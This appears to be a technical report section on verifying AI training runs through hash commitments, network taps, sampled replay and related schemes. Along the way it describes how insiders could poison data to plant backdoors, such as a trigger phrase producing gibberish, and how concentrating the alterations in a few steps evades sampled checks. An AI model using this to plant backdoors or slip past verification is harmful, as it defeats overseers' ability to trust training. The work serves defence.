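A hash keeps its input secret only if nobody can guess that input. A learning rate has perhaps a few thousand plausible values, so an outsider who obtained the log could hash them all and see which one matches. Somebody with a copy of a book could check in the same way whether the laboratory trained on it. Cankaya and colleagues consider a case where each hash covers a message containing one token of a model's output. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens and otherwise predictable messages, an attacker could read every message by looking up its hash in a table. They estimate that one specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens of meaningful text in a month, and suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message.

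The laboratory can prevent guessing by adding a salt, a long random number that it hashes together with the item. To open the commitment, it reveals both. Each item needs its own salt, because an inclusion proof reveals the hash of the neighbouring item, and a shared salt would let the recipient guess that item too. Salts for 11.1 billion documents would take about 355 gigabytes, but the laboratory can compute them from one secret key when it needs them instead of storing them. It then has to guard the key as carefully as the data, because a leak would make the contents guessable and losing every copy would make the commitments impossible to open.

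### Records that the trainer does not write

All these entries come from software that the laboratory's own staff run. A record from another source would be harder for an insider to falsify. One option is for the chips to log weights, as Shavit proposed, ideally with each chip signing its entries. Scher and Thiergart rate this as moderately feasible, needing one to five years of development, and consider it useful even on existing chips.

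Cankaya and colleagues instead propose to record all the traffic that enters or leaves a computing cluster. They wrote their April 2026 design for an agreement between rivals, in which one side operates the cluster and the other inspects it:

1. A device on every cable to the outside world hashes the passing data. It also overwrites unused fields and evens out the timing, since either could carry hidden messages.
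2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave, and both sides timestamp them on arrival.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

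Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can watch what those chips send. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds a safeguard in which several simple devices from different suppliers compute the same hashes and compare them.

The design is for clusters that answer users' requests. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of hashes would take up to 200 petabytes and a year of data up to 1,260 petabytes. They estimate that disks for the data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These estimates are deliberately high and assume a separate hash for every token. Nobody has yet built the complete device, and it would work only if guards and sensors ensure that no other connection exists.

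A training cluster exchanges much less data with the outside. The example run would take in about 60 terabytes of tokens and send out 2.8 petabytes of checkpoints. At one hash per megabyte, the hashes would fill about 92 gigabytes. The laboratory already plans to keep most of the data itself. If an insider brought in poisoned documents, the traffic record would contain hashes that match no declared file. It would also contain hashes of commands typed from outside. The laboratory would have to keep the keys for encrypted connections, or nobody could later read the hashed data.

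A tap at the boundary would miss an insider who used files already inside the cluster, or a program there that edited the weights. It also would not show which documents the chips used at which step. Taps between the machines could cover some of this, and Cankaya and colleagues are working on them. These taps would see far more traffic, since the gradients alone would come to 400 petabytes over the run, even if each crossed the network only once. If training is bit-exact, the laboratory would not need to store that traffic, because a replay on the same machine layout can reproduce the gradients. At one hash per megabyte, the hashes would take up about 13 terabytes, slightly less than a single checkpoint.

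## Checking a committed record by sampled replay

By the end of training, the partners hold a chain of hashes that nobody can change undetected. They still don't know whether the training matched it, because an insider's software could have hashed the official batch and trained on another. Replaying the whole run would settle this, but it would cost about $42 million in the example with a trillion weights and 200,000 steps. Volunteers might divide up the replay of every step of a small model like OPEN-1B, but for a frontier run the partners will probably have to replay a sample.

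### The procedure

1. The laboratory finishes the run, and the partners co-sign the last entry in the log.
2. The partners check the joins. The hash at the end of each segment must match the hash at the start of the next, and the last one must match the released weights. Without this check, they might replay segments of one run and receive the model from another.
3. They draw segments at random, using a number to which every partner has contributed.
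4. The laboratory opens the checkpoint at the start of each drawn segment, along with the data, settings and software. The partners compare each item with its hash in the log.
5. They replay the segment on matching machines with the original layout.
6. They compare the hash of the training state after every step. A mismatch starts the investigation described earlier for faults and tampering.

The segments to replay must be drawn after the record is committed, because an insider who knew which ones the partners would replay could tamper only with the others. *SciCheck* describes a subtler version of this problem in its own design, which fixes the total number of draws but reveals them in stages during training. After the last draw is revealed, the trainer knows that nobody will check the remaining segments. One remedy is to select each segment independently with the same small probability,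 so that earlier draws give no information about later ones.

### The chance of catching an alteration

Suppose *b* of the run's *N* segments contain an alteration. A single random draw misses them all with probability 1 − *b*/*N*. With *n* draws, the chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − (1 − b/N)ⁿ

The true chance is slightly higher if the partners never draw the same segment twice. The formula assumes that replaying an altered segment always exposes it, which is reasonable for bit-exact replay.

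If the example run keeps a checkpoint every 100 steps, it has 2,000 segments. Replaying 20 sampled segments costs about $420,000, or 1% of the training cost, and replaying 200 costs ten times as much.

| Altered segments | Chance of detection with 20 draws | With 200 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 50 | 40% | 99% |
| 235 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a trainer who cheats through much of the run, but to have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the partners would have to replay 1,900 of the 2,000 segments.

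An insider might not need to alter many documents to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

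If this holds for frontier models, a longer run gives the partners more segments to check but doesn't require the insider to add more documents. The chance of detection then depends on how the insider spreads the documents. If the insider scattered 250 unrecorded documents at random over the example run, they would fall in about 235 different segments, and a sample of twenty segments would probably include at least one of those.

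Poisoned text also works when it is concentrated in a few steps. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight model from its halfway point and, within 300 steps, planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. In the example run, 300 steps fill only three segments, so twenty draws would include one of them about 3% of the time.

Two of their other results are more encouraging. When batches had a high share of poisoned text, the attack needed more poisoned documents in total, possibly because the model has to be trained on such text over several successive updates. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the backdoor. Backdoors inserted late in a run may therefore be more likely to survive, which is a reason to sample the final segments more heavily. But the weakening varied between the three settings they compared, so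 the partners shouldn't skip the early segments.

The partners should also replay segments they have reason to doubt, such as those around a rollback or an unusually large change in the weights. They still need to sample segments at random, because otherwise an insider could avoid replay by tampering only with segments that don't look suspicious.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

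Sampled replay of training goes back to Proof-of-Learning, the scheme that Shavit drew on. Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Later researchers showed that a trainer could forge Proof-of-Learning records with less computation than honest training takes.

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. They assume an adversary who may use more computing power than the original run did and wants to hide which data went into the model. They use two main tools in addition to replay.

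Their first tool ties the random seed to the dataset:

seed = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₖ) ‖ r )

The seed is a hash of the training documents and a 32-bit number, which the trainer picks so that several runs can use the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one document changes the whole order. A trainer therefore can't design a document for a particular moment in training, because adding it would reorder all the data, including that document.

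The trainer can still choose among about four billion values of r. In a shared laboratory, the partners can remove that choice by using their jointly drawn number as r.

The other tool relies on memorization. A model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the measure is:

M(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d

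Suppose the average error on unseen text is 3.00. If the error on a document is 2.98 at one checkpoint and 2.90 at the next, M rises from 0.02 to 0.10, which suggests that the model read the document between the two checkpoints. A rise for a single document is weak evidence, but the pattern is clear when M is averaged over a sample of documents from a segment.

Choi and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and on published Pythia models with up to a billion weights. With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training, so a verifier can apply them to every segment. The tests detected records that joined two separate runs and records with checkpoints that no training had produced. They could also distinguish an honestly reported segment from one that had skipped 5% of its data.

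The memorization test cannot detect extra documents, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. Large additions were detectable in other ways. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% from a different source, moved the weights unusually far, and retraining the segment confirmed the difference. But a modest amount of added data in a few segments, or small edits to the weights, could carry a backdoor, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that both would escape detection.

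The seed rule also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. Memorization was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but a backdoor added then might be the most likely to last.

The seed rule is worth adopting in a shared laboratory because it adds almost no overhead. The memorization test takes little compute and can check segments that nobody replays, but it mainly addresses the suspicion that the training never happened as described. It does little to detect an insider who adds 250 documents to an otherwise honest run.

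### Further constraints on a false record

Baker and colleagues list other conditions that a training record could be required to meet, each making a false record harder to construct. The last column below shows what a shared laboratory would need for each condition.

| Constraint | Example | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Initial weights and data order follow from a verified seed | Jointly drawn seed |
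| Computing power | The cluster's known jobs leave little capacity for preparing a false record | Log of every job, including failed ones |
| Intermediate results | Gradients, optimizer state and values inside the model also match | Hashes from within each step |
| Independent logs | The replay matches values logged by chips or network taps | Signing chips or taps |
| Time and order | A result existed by a certain time, or depends on a number a partner had just supplied | Timestamps and co-signed roots |
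| Usual patterns | Weights do not jump, recent data show memorization, and most gradients differ from one another | Checkpoints and some stored gradients |
| Response to changes | Replacing the data or part of the algorithm has the expected effect | A facility for experiments |
| Code and data | The program has the structure of ordinary training | Source code and the origin of the data |

The constraint on code deals with the trick mentioned at the start, in which a "training" program copies hidden weights out of its data and still replays perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only programs of this form:

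W(i+1) = W(i) + u( g(1), …, g(i) )

Here g(i) is the gradient of the error on batch i, and u is a simple function of the gradients so far, perhaps limited to 10,000 characters of code. The partners could replace the laboratory's gradient calculation with one they trust and check whether the results match. A program that copied weights from the data would not fit this form. The partners would have to allow a few extra terms, because some legitimate programs, such as those that use AdamW or expert-routing biases, would not quite fit it.

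Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. Researchers have tested few of them, and someone may find an attack that satisfies them all. Partners in a shared laboratory are in a better position than a verifier facing a hostile developer, because they see the log grow during training and can inspect the code before it runs.

### Replaying steps while the run continues

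To replay a segment after the run, the partners need a stored checkpoint at its start. Liu and Sharma avoid this in their system, Training Witnesses, by replaying some steps immediately, while the training state is still in the machines' memory. At every update, the system does the following:

1. It hashes the batch, and records a short sketch of the weights and a hash of the optimizer state.
2. It carries out the update and records the new sketch and hash.
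3. It computes a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from the record so far. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the original.
5. It signs the entry, adds it to the hash chain and changes the signing key, so that nobody can use the current key to sign a different version of an old entry.

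Because the draw comes after the system has recorded the result, the trainer cannot cheat only on steps that will go unchecked.

#### Sketches and hashes

The system makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hashing the much smaller results. Liu and Sharma prove that, in exact arithmetic, changing a small number of weights always changes the sketch. For a row of 4,096 weights and a random matrix with 41 columns, any edit that leaves the sketch unchanged must alter at least 42 weights in that row. A verifier with the finished model can recompute the sketch, even on hardware that rounds slightly differently.

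The optimizer state needs no such flexibility, so the system uses a stricter hash for it, computed in several rounds with secret random multipliers. Each round has at most a one-half chance of missing a difference, so twenty rounds miss it less than once in a million times. The system also hashes every short run of tokens in the training data. Someone who has a text can then check whether the model trained on it, and a trainer can show that a test set was not in the data.

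#### Results and cost

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the system, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The system didn't alter the training, and in a short test the training error was identical with and without it.

It also almost always detected data that had been inserted, removed or substituted in the amounts earlier research had found effective for poisoning. The measured detection rates closely matched the theory. However, these experiments used at most two GPUs. A frontier run splits its state across thousands, and nobody has measured the overhead of copying and checking that state at that scale.

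#### Trust in the protected program

The system's security depends on a small protected program that holds the keys and makes the draws. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't change, copy or imitate this program, even though it runs on the trainer's machines. Their proof uses a cryptographic method to guarantee this. The working version instead relies on obfuscation, or scrambling the program's code to make it hard to understand. It also checks the surrounding Python software for interference, on what they call a best-effort basis.

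As a test, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 to produce a false record that would pass the check, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They don't present this as a full security audit, and an insider with administrator rights might have months to try.

A shared laboratory can do better than obfuscation by drawing the samples with random numbers that the partners themselves send in after each commitment, and by running the replays on machines operated by a different delegation. An insider would then have to get a false record past equipment outside their control.

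The proof is also weaker for the weights than for the optimizer state. If an edit to the weights leaves the sketch unchanged, the replay can detect it only by comparing one random weight, so it will usually miss the edit. In an experiment, Liu and Sharma searched for harmful edits that the sketch would miss, but it detected all the ones they report. A shared laboratory could remove this weakness by hashing every weight, as OPEN-1B does.

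It would also have to keep an exact copy of the old weights. Training Witnesses recovers them by subtracting the update from the new weights, but subtraction may not restore the original bits, as Meituan found when undoing updates.

The proof assumes that an aborted run counts as rejected, but large runs crash every few hours, so restarts need their own rule. If a step has been selected for replay, the partners should insist on replaying it even if the run then returns to an earlier checkpoint. Otherwise an insider could use a restart to avoid the check.

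#### Attacks in a few steps

The data attacks in these experiments were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch. Replaying 1% of steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents if each falls in a different step, but only a 1% chance if they all fall in the same step.

Still, drawing single steps is much better than drawing segments of 100, although both cost 1% of the training. Consider the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted within 300 steps:

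| Where the poisoned text is | Twenty segments of 100 steps | 1% of single steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 steps | 3% | 95% |
| Every fifth step, or 60 in all | 3% | 45% |
| One step | 1% | 1% |

Sampling single steps spreads the same amount of replay over many more points in the run. The partners could also do this after the run, but only if the laboratory had saved the state before each sampled step, and it could not know in advance which steps would be sampled.

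An edit to the weights between two steps is easier to find, because the hash after one step would not match the hash before the next. Comparing the two hashes reveals the edit without any replay, provided that the software hashes every weight and reports the hashes correctly.

#### Fewer stored checkpoints

With immediate replay, the laboratory needs to keep a copy of the training state only until the replay matches. In the example run, the system would replay about 2,000 steps, or one every 39 minutes. If segments are instead replayed after the run, the laboratory must store up to 2,000 full checkpoints until the draw, at the cost worked out earlier.

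The system still has to copy the state before it knows whether the next step will be selected for checking. It can do so before every step, or copy less often and replay forward from the last copy. Liu and Sharma balance the overhead of copying against that of replaying in much the same way as the Young/Daly rule. If making a copy took as long as a training step, copying about every 14 steps would add the least overhead.

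Immediate replay also uses the original software while it is still in place, and it can reveal faults early. But it does not help if somebody asks a year later about a step that was not sampled. A laboratory could therefore also keep widely spaced checkpoints and regenerate the states between them.

### What a tolerance lets through

All these probabilities assume that replaying an altered step exposes the alteration. When the replay allows a tolerance, it sometimes won't. If a replay exposes an altered segment with probability *p*, the formula becomes:

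1 − (1 − p × b/N)ⁿ

With fifty altered segments, twenty draws and *p* = 0.5, the chance of detection falls from 40% to 22%.

*SciCheck* shows how this happens in practice. From the plan that the trainer posted beforehand, called a blueprint, the verifier knows what an honest run should have computed. After the run, the verifier replays ten random segments of 50 steps each and calculates an error for each one:

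error = distance between the replayed and recorded end weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the replay

An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 means the replay ended as far from the recorded result as from its own starting point. To set the tolerance, the verifier replays segments of their own honest run and multiplies the largest error by ten.

The tests used three kinds of small network, each with at most about 500,000 weights. The spot-check rejected every run where the attacker had tampered with the gradients or data labels throughout, since any draw would land on an altered segment. When the attacker had made up the last 10% of a run, between 31% and 47% of the runs passed the full set of checks. Ten draws should miss the made-up part about 35% of the time, and 29 draws would miss it less than 5% of the time. If the attacker changed only one segment, the chance of a draw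 landing on it would be 1.5% to 12%. *SciCheck* also compares statistics of the gradients with those of an honest run, but this did not detect made-up stretches when the attacker had copied the statistics from genuine training.

In one of the three networks, some GPU calculations varied from run to run, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, the verifier would accept a replay whose weights differed from the recorded weights by most of the distance the recorded weights had moved. In one case, the verifier sampled a segment that the attacker had partly made up. The first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, and the run passed because the error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

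*OVIG* uses a tighter tolerance by comparing gradients instead of weights. Operations such as clipping, which limits the size of an update, can shrink an alteration's effect on the weights. A single total distance can also hide a large change to a few values, so *OVIG* compares the whole range of differences, from typical to most extreme.

*OVIG* tested its checks against attackers who knew how much difference the checks allowed and stayed within those limits. None changed the targeted behaviour, while the same kind of attack got past each of three earlier methods, including Proof-of-Learning, in at least one setting. The checks added 14.3% to the computation. This is better evidence for tolerances than the earlier methods provide, but it comes from particular attacks on outsourced fine-tuning and similar work. *OVIG* does not aim to catch alterations that leave no visible trace in the gradients,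 and it excludes attacks on the optimizer state.

A tolerance also causes false alarms. If each honest segment had a 0.5% chance of failing its replay, 200 honest replays would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Partners who kept seeing such failures might start to excuse real ones, or widen the tolerance.

Bit-exact replay closes this gap. The partners compare hashes, so they don't have to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and they can detect even a small alteration in a replayed step. An insider could still avoid detection by altering steps that the partners never replay, or through harmful data and code that are already in the record.

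### Zero-knowledge proofs in place of replay

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace replay. It is a short piece of data, checkable by anyone within seconds, that shows a computation followed its declared rules without revealing the weights or the training data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the step trains only a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that proving the full training process would take far too much computation for language models, and instead proves how well a finished model scores on texts that an auditor chooses. The main calculations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights, but a good score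 does not rule out a hidden backdoor. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes proving only sampled steps of a frontier run, and estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. The paper also states that nobody has yet demonstrated a proof of the gradient calculation for a model with even a million weights. This presumably refers to the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, since the fine-tuning system first converts its numbers to another form. The proposed design still requires bit-exact training, hashes committed during the run and stored states to prove from, so a laboratory that hopes to use such proofs later has to keep much the same record now as it would for replay.
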